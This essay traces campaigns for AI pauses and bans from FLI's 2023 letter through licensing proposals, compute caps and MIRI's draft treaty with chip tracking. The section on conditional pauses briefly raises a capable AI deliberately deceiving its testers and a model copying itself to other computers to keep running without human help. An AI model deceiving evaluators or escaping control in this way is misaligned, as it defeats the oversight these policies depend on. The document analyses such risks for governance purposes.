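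Which of these outcomes occurs depends mainly on how companies spend their money during the pause. At Belrose's rate, the computing power a dollar buys grows only about 15% in six months. The rest of the 2.2-fold increase, nearly a doubling, must come from using more chips or running them for longer. Companies that knew they could resume in six months would probably keep buying chips and building data centres, so they would probably catch up quickly. With no end date, investors would have less reason to pay for chips that might sit idle.

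A six-month pause would therefore probably have delayed later models by much less than six months. The jump in capability at the end would also have been fairly mild. On the estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, changes made after pre-training could already improve a model more than 2.2 times the compute would, so developers were used to jumps of this size. The jump would have been somewhat larger than 2.2-fold, because researchers would have kept finding better training methods during the pause, which Alexander thought would slow them only slightly.

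The overhang grows quickly with the length of the pause. At the same rate, two years of growth is a factor of 25, although companies probably wouldn't keep buying chips at full speed for two years if they couldn't use them for training. Belrose's objection is much stronger against a long halt that doesn't restrict chips than against FLI's six months. The main problem with a six-month pause is that it would have achieved little unless people had used the time well.

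### Conditional pauses

An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory argued in the debate for a conditional pause. One possible trigger was a model that could do most of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Development would resume once the developer had good evidence that the danger would not arise. The researcher thought this would win wider support than a blanket halt, because most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, but admitted that a blanket halt was easier to explain to the public.

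Some companies were beginning to adopt a version of this idea called a responsible scaling policy. The developer states in advance which test results would call for stronger protections, and commits to pause if those protections aren't ready. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop the idea, described Anthropic's new policy as an example in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Anthropic had named the results that would trigger its next level of precautions, which included security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal the model. Before going beyond that level, it had to define the following one and get its board's approval. Christiano wanted better tests, and effective independent oversight because the company's own board could approve changes to the policy.

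Karnofsky and Christiano recommended conditional pauses, but both also saw reason to pause immediately. Karnofsky wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause at once, and the pause would cover new chips and better training methods as well as larger models. It would end when people knew how to go a bit further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and begin again before they went beyond that. He thought this stopping and starting could go on for decades. Christiano thought the safest course in an ideal world was to pause immediately until people were better prepared.

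They recommended something weaker because they doubted that campaigners would get the pause they asked for. Karnofsky feared a "partial pause", in which some countries stopped and others didn't, or governments banned large training runs while chips and methods kept improving. Christiano thought a pause in the West alone, with no limit on chips, might lead to faster growth later and drive developers to countries with laxer rules. A conditional pause could also attract people who thought the danger was remote, since they would expect the pause never to begin.

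Karnofsky thought it would probably be good if the United States passed a law, with no end date, against training runs larger than those of the time. The implicit intention would be to keep the law until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. He held this view even if enforcement was weak at first and other countries had not joined. But he thought it would be bad if a president imposed a pause by an order that the next president was likely to overturn, with patchy enforcement and nothing to slow progress in chips or methods. He had little confidence in either judgement. Still, unlike the law he favoured, the order was likely to end for reasons unrelated to safety.

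Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Scaling policies let those companies keep working, so readers had some reason to be suspicious. But he openly preferred a pause that would have cost both companies a great deal, and he wanted regulation stricter than anything they would impose on themselves.

The strongest objection to a conditional pause is that it depends on tests revealing the danger in time. Alexander suggested that a capable system might deliberately deceive its testers, or be dangerous even inside a test environment. Yudkowsky's worry about crossing lines without noticing applies here too. Christiano thought that clear signs of dangerous abilities would probably appear before a catastrophe, and that very good policies could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A commenter called this wild,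 arguing that even perfect tests would probably lead to a pause of only a few years. Christiano answered that good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult, and that he was assuming international regulation as well as promises by companies.

Christiano thought a conditional pause would get most of the benefit of a full pause and was much more likely to happen. He didn't offer it as a complete solution. He conceded that a tenfold cut in risk might still leave a 1% chance of human extinction, and that people could fairly object to calling that "responsible".

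A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the same period, examines how frontier developers could all pause when one of them finds that a model has sufficiently dangerous abilities. FLI also wanted a pause to include "all key actors", but in this approach the discovery would set the starting date.

Events in August 2026 offered a partial test. OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that its forthcoming Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Altman said the company had always promised to act if abilities outpaced safety. Around the same week, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The companies may both have been right, since they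 were assessing different models. But each was assessing its own models, which is the weakness that Christiano had wanted independent oversight to fix.

### PauseAI's two conditions

PauseAI, which formed in May 2023, adopted FLI's word "pause" without the six-month limit. It wanted to halt training of the most powerful general AI systems until people knew how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

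FLI's 2025 conditions for lifting its prohibition on superintelligence, a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, look very similar to the earlier ones. Both sets have one condition about safety and one about the public, and both conditions must be met, but the details differ in ways that could matter.

PauseAI's safety condition is that people actually know how to build the systems safely, while FLI's is that scientists broadly agree that they do. FLI's condition is easier to check, because one can survey scientists, but scientists can agree and be wrong. PauseAI's is closer to what everyone wants, but somebody would still have to decide when people knew enough, probably by asking scientists.

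The conditions about the public differ more. PauseAI's condition of democratic control concerns who governs a system once it exists, while FLI's condition of public support concerns whether people want it built. Voters might support a private company building and running a superintelligence, which would satisfy FLI's condition but not PauseAI's. They might also oppose one that an elected government would control.

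PauseAI's threshold was also lower than that of a prohibition on superintelligence. It wanted to stop the training of the most powerful general systems of the day, so its halt would have affected the leading companies at once. A prohibition on superintelligence lets them keep improving their models until a project comes close to superintelligence.

Like PauseAI, Greg Colbourn proposed a condition of this kind. The title of his EA Forum post of 12 October 2023 called for a global stop to frontier AI development until there was a consensus on "x-safety", meaning safety from existential catastrophe. That is quite close to the first condition FLI set two years later. Yudkowsky and PauseAI had both asked for halts with no end date by May 2023, so campaigners can't have got the idea from the failure of the six-month pause. At most, that failure made the idea more attractive to FLI.

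### The one-sentence statement on extinction

In the same month that PauseAI formed, the Center for AI Safety released a statement that did not call for a pause at all. The statement was a single 22-word sentence, which Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) printed in full. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

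Altman signed the statement, as did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. None of the three had been among the prominent signatories of FLI's letter. Fortune pointed out that Altman had criticised that letter for lacking technical nuance, and that the 22-word statement hardly contained more.

The laboratory chiefs had an obvious reason to prefer the shorter text, since signing it committed them to nothing. It didn't name an activity to restrain, a threshold, a starting date, a duration or anyone who had to act. A signatory could want an immediate worldwide halt, or could think the best way to reduce the risk was for his own company to build advanced AI first. Still, the signatures of people building the technology made it much harder after May 2023 to dismiss the risk of extinction as a fear that only outsiders held.

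FLI's letter had hurt its supporters more. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, later judged that opponents had used it against anyone who raised AI risk. The fixed period made this easy, because once six months had passed with neither a pause nor a disaster, they could call the letter a false alarm, even though FLI had never predicted a disaster within that time. In October 2023, Karnofsky had similarly worried that a partial pause might collapse because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf".

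## What campaigners asked for after the six months ran out

The six months that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had asked for ended on 22 September 2023, and no laboratory had made the public commitment to pause that FLI wanted. In *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, Hurst reported that more companies had joined the race, with Meta releasing Llama 2 and Anthropic releasing Claude 2. Neither release shows that a company exceeded FLI's limit, because both models were probably weaker than GPT-4. In that month's newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, FLI conceded that a pause "never materialized".

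### Registration, audits and licences

FLI could have asked for another six months. It set no new deadline in the press release it issued the day before, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), and asked governments to:

- make companies register large accumulations of computing resources
- set up a rigorous process for auditing the risks and biases of powerful AI systems
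- require a licence to deploy such a system, which a developer could get only by proving that it was safe, secure and ethical

FLI published the release with statements from eight prominent signatories of the letter, none of whom asked for another pause. Albergotti asked Max Tegmark, FLI's president, whether the world needed another letter soon. Tegmark answered that FLI and others had already described in detail what they wanted, and that politicians now had to act.

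Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, wanted political leaders to have the technical and legal means to steer AI development, and to halt it when it became dangerous. "The steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now," he said in the release. In an opinion piece for The Hill, *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*, he proposed that a federal agency keep a registry of giant AI experiments and work with chipmakers to build safety features into their hardware. He also wanted the US government to be able, at minimum, to trigger a pause. FLI had called for an immediate pause in March, whereas Aguirre's September proposal was to give the government the ability to order one, and he didn't specify what should lead it to do so.

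Aguirre told Axios that the coming British summit on AI safety was the best hope for "slowing down" AI, which Axios called a "subtle reframing" of the six-month goal. The Hill's headline also described the letter as a "call to slow AI development", though that wording may have been the newspaper's own. But Tegmark, also at FLI, still thought a pause was necessary, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*.

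The September demands were not new. In the PDF of its release, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) linked them to its April brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*, which had already recommended that governments give a company access to large amounts of computing power only after a full risk assessment, and that independent auditors certify high-risk systems before deployment. Twelve days before the deadline, *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) asked for licences for large training runs and a ban on deploying any system that failed an audit. FLI had wanted both a pause and regulation since the spring, so the end of the six months did not prompt its call for licensing, though by September only regulation looked achievable.

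FLI proposed to the British government that the countries at the summit meet again every six months. It suggested holding the next meeting in May 2024 and wanted governments to have a plan for a global AI agency ready by then.

Regulation also had a practical advantage over a second letter, because a law doesn't need AI developers' consent. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter's authors had hurt their cause by losing credibility with developers. That loss would matter more for another voluntary request than for a law. Sam Altman of OpenAI had also told US politicians that he favoured an agency to license the most powerful systems, as Hurst noted, so FLI could ask for something that the head of the leading laboratory supported, at least in principle.

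### Tegmark's approval agency

In September, Tegmark described to Albergotti an "FDA for AI", a regulator modelled on the American drug agency. He wanted one first in individual countries and then internationally.

A company would have to prove to the agency's experts that its model was safe, whereas without an agency somebody else has to show that the model is dangerous. The difference matters most when nobody can tell whether a model is safe, which FLI thought was usually the case with the newest models.

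Tegmark expected such a rule to cause pauses without anyone fixing their length. A laboratory might wait three months if its evidence satisfied the regulator by then, or ten years if researchers needed that long to find a convincing test. This would avoid the criticism that the six-month length was arbitrary.

Albergotti objected that regulators can test a drug only after somebody has made it, and that with AGI this may already be too late. Tegmark answered that governments heavily regulate even research on dangerous viruses. Albergotti replied that a virus had escaped from a laboratory anyway and killed many people (the origin of Covid-19 is still disputed), and Tegmark said this only showed that the rules should be stronger. He may be right about viruses, but if a single escape of a superintelligence could kill everybody, as some people fear, regulators couldn't strengthen the rules afterwards.

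In its press release that month, FLI asked for licences to deploy systems, but a laboratory could still train a dangerous model without one and keep it on its own computers. In its advice to the British government the same month, FLI also asked for licences for large training runs, and only this version deals with Albergotti's objection.

How close FLI's licensing demand came to a ban also depended on how much proof of safety regulators required. Drug companies can run trials on a sample of patients, but nobody had a comparable test for advanced AI. Aguirre wrote in The Hill that AI companies would not guarantee the public's safety "because they cannot". If he was right, a regulator that insisted on proof would have to reject every application for the most advanced systems, and licensing would amount to an indefinite ban. A more lenient regulator would approve systems that FLI considered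 unsafe.

### The safety standards of October 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out its demands more fully in its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)*, published on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit. FLI borrowed four safety levels from Anthropic's responsible scaling policy but proposed making the requirements legally binding. It objected that Anthropic's policy let development continue for as long as the company itself considered it safe. Under FLI's version, laboratories would have to satisfy government-appointed experts.

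Either a model's abilities or its training compute could put it in a level. In a table that the Future of Life Institute (2023) published with the policy, the third level begins at 10^26 training operations or at abilities that could cause major harm. The developer of a model at that level would need a national authority to approve its safety plan in advance.

The fourth level covered what FLI called "AGI pursuit", the attempt to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Five weeks after the pause letter's deadline, FLI proposed that an international agency oversee this level and that, until one existed, developers would need the approval of the United Nations Security Council. Because each of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States, China and Russia, can veto its decisions, this would in practice have been close to a ban on AGI that only the great powers together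 could lift.

FLI asked for an immediate pause on every system that failed to meet the standards, but didn't present this as a ban. Near the end of the same document, however, it wrote "let's not pause AI", and proposed that companies stop training ever-larger models until they met reasonable safety standards. The two passages are compatible because FLI distinguished the pursuit of AGI from "commercial AI", such as medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and the language models people already used at work. It argued that most of the benefits people were excited about came from commercial AI and did not require AGI.

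This distinction made the demand easier to accept. In March, FLI had asked companies to stop at GPT-4, the best product on the market. Now it could tell people they would keep the AI they liked. The prohibition FLI proposed in October 2025 has the same advantage.

### Aguirre's proposal to close the gates

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) began as an essay that he published in November 2023, eight weeks after the deadline. In that first version he wanted governments to "close the gate" to general-purpose AI more capable than humans, by capping both the compute that goes into a neural network and the speed at which anyone may run it. (A neural network is the type of model behind nearly all modern AI.) He described one way this could happen:

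1. The US government asks companies to stop, indefinitely, all new training runs above the cap.
2. Within about a year, it makes companies register training runs as small as a hundredth of the cap. Chipmakers add controls to their hardware, so that a large cluster needs regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep working.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips agree to create a UN agency with similar powers.
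4. The agency agrees caps with the member countries, which give them the force of law, and it can refuse permission for any computation that exceeds them.

The agency could later raise the cap if it judged this safe and advisable, and Aguirre suggested provable guarantees of safety as the standard. The prohibition therefore had no end date but could be lifted if a condition was met. Unlike FLI's letter, his plan specified who would decide whether the condition was met. He did not set the size of the cap, but he used 10^25 operations as an example in a footnote.

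Aguirre's main argument was that nobody knows how far AI can advance before humans irreversibly lose control of it, which might happen with the next generation of models or the one after. He also thought that a company that had spent heavily on a system would be under enormous pressure to use it, and that somebody might leak or steal it. He therefore called it "a dangerous road" to develop systems first and then decide whether they were deeply unsafe. This argument resembles Albergotti's objection to the approval agency, and it is a reason to prefer capping training to testing finished models.

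Aguirre also argued that people would lose fairly little by waiting. They can build superhuman AI later, under better control, and still enjoy nearly all of the benefits, whereas they may not be able to undo a mistake. This is persuasive if the delay is short, but less so for somebody who is ill now and whom a more advanced system would have cured. Aguirre acknowledged a real question about whether getting such cures sooner was worth the risk.

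He admitted that better chips and training methods would weaken the cap over time, as they do any compute threshold. He considered it a first step that would establish the means of enforcement.

### The first anniversary

Aguirre published this essay under his own name. Writing for FLI on the letter's first anniversary, in March 2024, he asked for much less. He called the letter's measures more urgent than ever and went through most of them again, including audited safety protocols, stronger regulators and legal liability, but he did not ask for a new pause or a cap on compute.

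He complained that the companies had, if anything, sped up since the letter and were spending vast sums on infrastructure for larger models. Even companies that took safety seriously, he wrote, were experimenting until their models became obviously dangerous, and only then considering a pause. He compared this to braking after a car's front wheels have gone over a cliff. This is a fair criticism of conditional pauses if the danger appears suddenly.

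Aguirre had largely given up on the laboratories, concluding from the companies' behaviour that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside", by lawmakers. A year earlier, FLI had asked laboratories to act first and governments to step in only if they refused.

He also argued that people could get the benefits of AI, such as better healthcare and scientific discoveries, without vastly more powerful and opaque systems. He wanted people to invest in narrower, controllable systems that solve particular problems. He had made a similar point in The Hill six months before, and made it central to the 2025 version of his essay, where he called such systems "Tool AI". Tegmark's comparison with drug approval also reappeared when FLI launched its statement in October 2025.

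The Future of Life Institute's newsletter that month, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024), described "an unbelievable amount of progress and momentum". Aguirre cited President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, the declaration 28 countries had signed at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

### California's veto and the end of Biden's order

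In September 2023, Aguirre told Axios he was hopeful that the United States would pass AI legislation in 2024. A year later there was still no federal law on AI safety, and campaigners' best prospect was a California bill, SB 1047. According to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024), it would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train. Because so many AI companies are in California, the bill would in effect have set a national standard. The technology industry lobbied hard against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

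Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Newsom vetos 'well-intentioned' AI safety bill* (2024). He promised to keep working on a law. He wanted to regulate systems by how they were used, whereas FLI wanted to regulate them by how powerful they were, because it thought a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous whatever its owner intended.

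FLI was furious about the veto and headed its next newsletter *On SB 1047, Gov. Newsom Caves to Big Tech*. The day after the veto, Aguirre wrote in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024) that the lobbying showed that companies believed they should "play by their own rules". He noted that the bill would only have held the largest companies to the basic safety testing they had already promised to do. In 2023 he had dismissed the companies' promises to the White House as not nearly good enough. By 2024 FLI was backing a bill that would have enforced promises of this kind but included neither licences nor a pause.

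In the statement, Aguirre called for state, federal and global legislation to hold the companies to their commitments, which was much the same demand as before. He did not conclude there that asking for less had gained nothing and that it would be better to ask for what he really wanted, though a campaigner could reasonably have drawn that conclusion from what had happened.

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the first of the gains Aguirre had listed ten months earlier. Less than two months later, Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, the expanded version of his 2023 essay. He mentions neither the veto nor the revoked order in its executive summary or introduction. He comes closest in a footnote, where he complains that companies were developing such a risky technology with "near-zero government oversight".

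Aguirre argues that action is urgent because AI has advanced. He cites forecasters with good track records who gave a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five. He also thinks AI is contributing more and more to its own improvement. His plan is similar to the 2023 one, with hard caps on compute. It includes a form of licensing, which would require developers of the most dangerous systems to guarantee their safety before building them. He now adds that humanity as a whole should decide whether to go further, and only once it has the scientific understanding and institutions to do so safely. This is close to the two conditions FLI set in October 2025.

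The setbacks may still have influenced FLI in ways it didn't write down, since people rarely say in a manifesto that their previous strategy failed. But the idea of an open-ended ban can't have come from those setbacks, because Aguirre had proposed one ten months before the veto.

### Whether the missed deadline led to the ban

FLI's first demand after the six months ran out was for licensing. It then supported a California bill that was milder than either the pause or the licences, and it published its call to prohibit superintelligence 25 months after the deadline. These dates fit poorly with the simple explanation that FLI asked for a ban because its request for a pause got nothing.

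The idea of a halt with no fixed end also predated the deadline, even within FLI. In its April 2023 brief, published three weeks after the date on the letter, FLI described its request as a pause "until they have protocols in place" to ensure that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI did not mention an end date alongside this condition. Five months of the original six remained, so FLI can't have been reacting to the failure of the six-month pause.

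The missed deadline probably did change whom FLI addressed. It is hard to persuade a company to stop voluntarily and indefinitely while its rivals may carry on, so a request to companies almost has to be for a short pause. Governments regularly pass rules with no end date, so once FLI had given up on voluntary restraint, it no longer needed to set a time limit. This allowed FLI to call for an open-ended ban but didn't require it to, since it could have kept asking for licensing, which has no end date either.

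Aguirre's essay is the best evidence for a closer link. He published it only eight weeks after the deadline, and disappointment may well have encouraged him to write it. But his argument would have applied just as well if every laboratory had paused from March to September, unless they had used the time to find a way to prove their next models were safe.

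## Detailed plans to prevent superintelligence, 2024 to 2025

FLI's demands of 2023 left many practical details open. Campaigners and researchers later published four fuller plans for stopping anyone from building superintelligence. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and Aguirre expanded his essay into *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025. MIRI's governance team produced the other two plans. In May, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) described how the world could prepare to halt AI development. In November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a draft treaty to halt it.

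| Plan | Threshold | Duration | Lifting condition | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Narrow Path* | AI that people can't control | Controls strong enough to hold for 20 years | A science of building advanced AI under human control | National laws and institutions, then international oversight |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations to train a model, 10^20 a second to run it | No end date | Scientific understanding, and a decision by humanity as a whole | The United States first, then other countries, with limits built into chips |
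| Barnett and Scher | "Dangerous" AI activities, with no figure | A pause of months to years, then a moratorium of years to decades or longer | Justified confidence that there will be no catastrophe | Governments able to shut projects down |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations to train a model | No end date, potentially decades | A proven record of alignment research, expert consensus and controls on misuse | A US-Chinese council, inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |

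Three of the four plans appeared before FLI published its statement in October 2025, so FLI had several examples of an open-ended ban to draw on.

### ControlAI's 20 years

ControlAI divided its plan into three phases. Countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions to stop the development of AI that people can't control. They would then build international institutions, so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer couldn't undo the controls. After that, scientists would have time to learn how to measure intelligence and engineer AI that is safe by design.

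ControlAI wrote that the opening measures, if governments carried them out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for the next 20 years. This figure describes how strong the controls have to be, and ControlAI did not promise that companies could start building superintelligence in 2044. The closest thing to a condition for lifting the controls is the work of the last phase, and nobody can know in advance how long that work will take.

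While the report was new, FLI interviewed ControlAI's founder on its podcast about the plan. The episode, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, covered the monitoring of training runs, the benefits of narrow AI and the case against AI that improves itself.

### Aguirre's higher cap

In 2023, Aguirre had used 10^25 operations as an example of a cap on training. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, he used 10^27, a hundred times more. The largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26, so they could grow by somewhat less than a factor of ten before reaching the new cap. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated, that would take less than about 17 months.

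He also proposed a limit of 10^20 operations a second on running a model, which is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do at full speed. This limit addresses improvements that come from using more compute after training, which a cap on training does not cover.

As in Aguirre's 2023 plan, the US government would begin by ordering companies to stop new training runs above the cap. The order would cover any company that was based in the United States, did business there or used American-made chips. The government would press other countries to do the same and warn them that it might lift its own pause if they refused, so the pause could end for a reason unrelated to safety. The threat would work on a country that feared the United States racing ahead more than it wanted to catch up, but a country that mainly wanted to catch up could refuse and be no worse off than before.

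Later enforcement would again rely on chips that need regular permission to keep working. In Aguirre's version, in *Keep the Future Human*, whoever controls the permissions could switch off a model by withholding the next permission, and a training run could produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and compute that went into it. Aguirre expected a very large Tool AI industry to survive under the caps.

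### A short pause and a long moratorium

Barnett and Scher wanted a global halt, but they recognised that governments weren't ready to agree to one. They mainly asked for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere if governments decided to. People who doubt that AI could cause extinction might still support this, since it would also help against terrorists who misuse AI. Aguirre had asked for something similar in September 2023, when he complained that AI had no brakes.

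They expected a halt to begin with a short pause, lasting months or perhaps years. If American companies had a big enough lead, the United States could pause alone, use its lead to negotiate with others, and show by its own sacrifice that it took the danger seriously. If the lead was small, China would have to stop at the same time.

Six months later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI estimated that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. FLI had argued in 2023 that other countries couldn't catch up in six months. By the MIRI estimate, a six-month pause by America alone in 2025 would have used up its whole lead.

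The short pause would give governments time to set up a moratorium lasting years, decades or even centuries. The moratorium would have to be global, because otherwise other countries would develop the same systems while it lasted. Some AI work could continue, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and the list of permitted work would grow as scientists understood more.

Barnett and Scher wrote that the world could lift the moratorium once it had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. In its 2023 letter, FLI had similarly written that developers should wait until "we are confident". The word "justified" matters because a company can be sincerely confident without good evidence. But Barnett and Scher did not settle who would judge the evidence, and they thought researchers had yet to discover many of the technical problems, let alone solve them. So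 in 2025 nobody could estimate when the test would be met.

An off switch also has the weakness of any conditional pause, which is that somebody has to decide to use it. Barnett and Scher included the question of when to use it among roughly 400 research questions. They wrote that false alarms could be costly and that using it too late would mean humanity loses.

### A limit of one-twentieth of GPT-4

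Under the November draft, no country could develop superintelligence or let anyone within its borders do so. Scher and colleagues define it as AI capable of planning and successfully carrying out the destruction of humanity. An inspector couldn't apply that definition to a model nobody has trained yet, so they also set limits in operations:

- Above 10^24, new training runs are illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must submit its code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
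- Below 10^22, a developer needs no permission.
- For a model that already existed when the agreement began, further training above 10^23 is illegal.

If a developer breaks the limits without authorisation, governments would assume that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, 20 times the limit of 10^24. FLI's 2023 pause would have let laboratories train models as powerful as GPT-4, but this agreement would have prohibited training GPT-4 itself. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025.

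The limit looks less severe when judged by what a model could do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. Over the 32 months from GPT-4's release to November 2025, that is a reduction by a factor of about 19, so a developer could by then have trained a model roughly as good as GPT-4 without exceeding the limit. This is a rough calculation from an average trend, but it fits DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025 and that took only 3 × 10^24 operations to train. Measured by ability instead of compute, MIRI's limit was therefore close to the one FLI proposed in March 2023.

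They deliberately set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they wanted a margin in case methods improved despite the agreement. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have. It required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

People could keep using existing AI services, because the agreement mainly restricts training. The agreement's technical body could also make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 operations.

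### Finding the chips

These limits are useful only if someone can detect illegal training runs. Scher and colleagues would require each country to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, register it within 120 days and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

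The limit is 16 because a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unregistered cluster just under the limit could cheat a little, but training an illegal model would be slow.

Inspectors would also have to check what registered chips were doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could fit cables that were too slow for training but still let finished models run. If they couldn't be sure what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

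New chips are easier to track than those already in use, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate existing data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be very difficult. The threshold of 16 is far below 100, so they also rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, and asylum for whistleblowers.

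### Restricting research

The draft would also restrict research on better ways to train general AI, on training across computers in different places, and on faster AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited parts of this research. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the compute limits would otherwise fail. If training became three times as efficient each year, a run at the 10^24 limit would match one of 10^26, roughly the largest of 2025, in a little over four years. Progress can also come suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor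 those even if governments could.

By the same arithmetic, ControlAI's goal of preventing superintelligence for 20 years was ambitious. Ten years at that rate would cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 59,000. The trend may well slow before then, but a plan that caps training compute for decades has to stop research, keep lowering the cap, or depend on researchers running out of ideas.

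To check that nobody was breaking the ban, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make this plausible. It would be much harder to watch the tens of thousands of people who attend the main AI conferences, and Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with a new idea and ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

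They cite as a precedent the American law of 1946 that made information about atomic weapons secret by default, even when private citizens produced it. They note that the courts never settled whether this is constitutional. The harm to science would probably also be greater with AI, since far more people use machine learning in their work than ever designed atomic bombs.

### Why the halt might last decades

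The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think it could last for decades, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough, so they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. They also think the world would need years to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

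They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions could include:

- alignment researchers with a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve
- an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a single, globally monitored project to develop AI further with due caution

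Demanding a record of success is better than asking for consensus alone. But success with weaker systems may not carry over to superintelligence, which nobody could test in advance.

None of these conditions appears in the articles of the draft treaty. The United States and China would form its executive council, at least at first, and could amend the treaty only if both agreed. Either country could therefore keep the ban in place for as long as it liked, whatever the scientists said, and both could agree to end it without meeting any of the conditions.

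One objection is that a short pause would be enough because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues reply that systems too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones might not be trying to help. They accept that this approach might work for developers far more cautious than today's, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

### Why they would not wait for clear signs of danger

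Developers can't reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. In a talk on the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

Scher and colleagues also argue that delay would make a halt harder to enforce and their plan less reliable. Once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones. A model that can do AI research might find training methods that get around limits on chips. Chips would also spread, and governments might build secret data centres. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much.

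Not knowing when AI will become dangerous is a weak reason by itself to halt development, since it would also have justified a halt in 2020, which would have prevented every useful chatbot since. The argument about enforcement is better because it gives a reason to stop at a particular time, before dangerous models and untracked chips exist. It also answers people like Christiano who prefer conditional pauses, because even if tests reveal the danger before a catastrophe, they may reveal it too late for a halt that relies on controlling training.

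Someone who thinks the danger is remote will still find the plan's drawbacks too great. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would forgo some benefits of AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that governments could abuse the powers to monitor people and chips. They answer that a 10% chance of human extinction, which many experts consider about right, would justify these drawbacks. Most of their case depends on that estimate, which they defend only briefly.

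### Inspections, vetoes and force

If a country broke the rules, others would normally begin with diplomacy, trade restrictions and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy a data centre by military force, even in a country that had never signed the agreement. Yudkowsky had proposed much the same in 2023. Scher and colleagues would also require a country using force to publish its reasons, stop once the threat had gone and submit to a review, and would forbid it to annex territory. They treat such attacks as self-defence under the United Nations Charter, though lawyers dispute whether a country may attack before a threat is imminent.

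A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would remain a possible target after it left.

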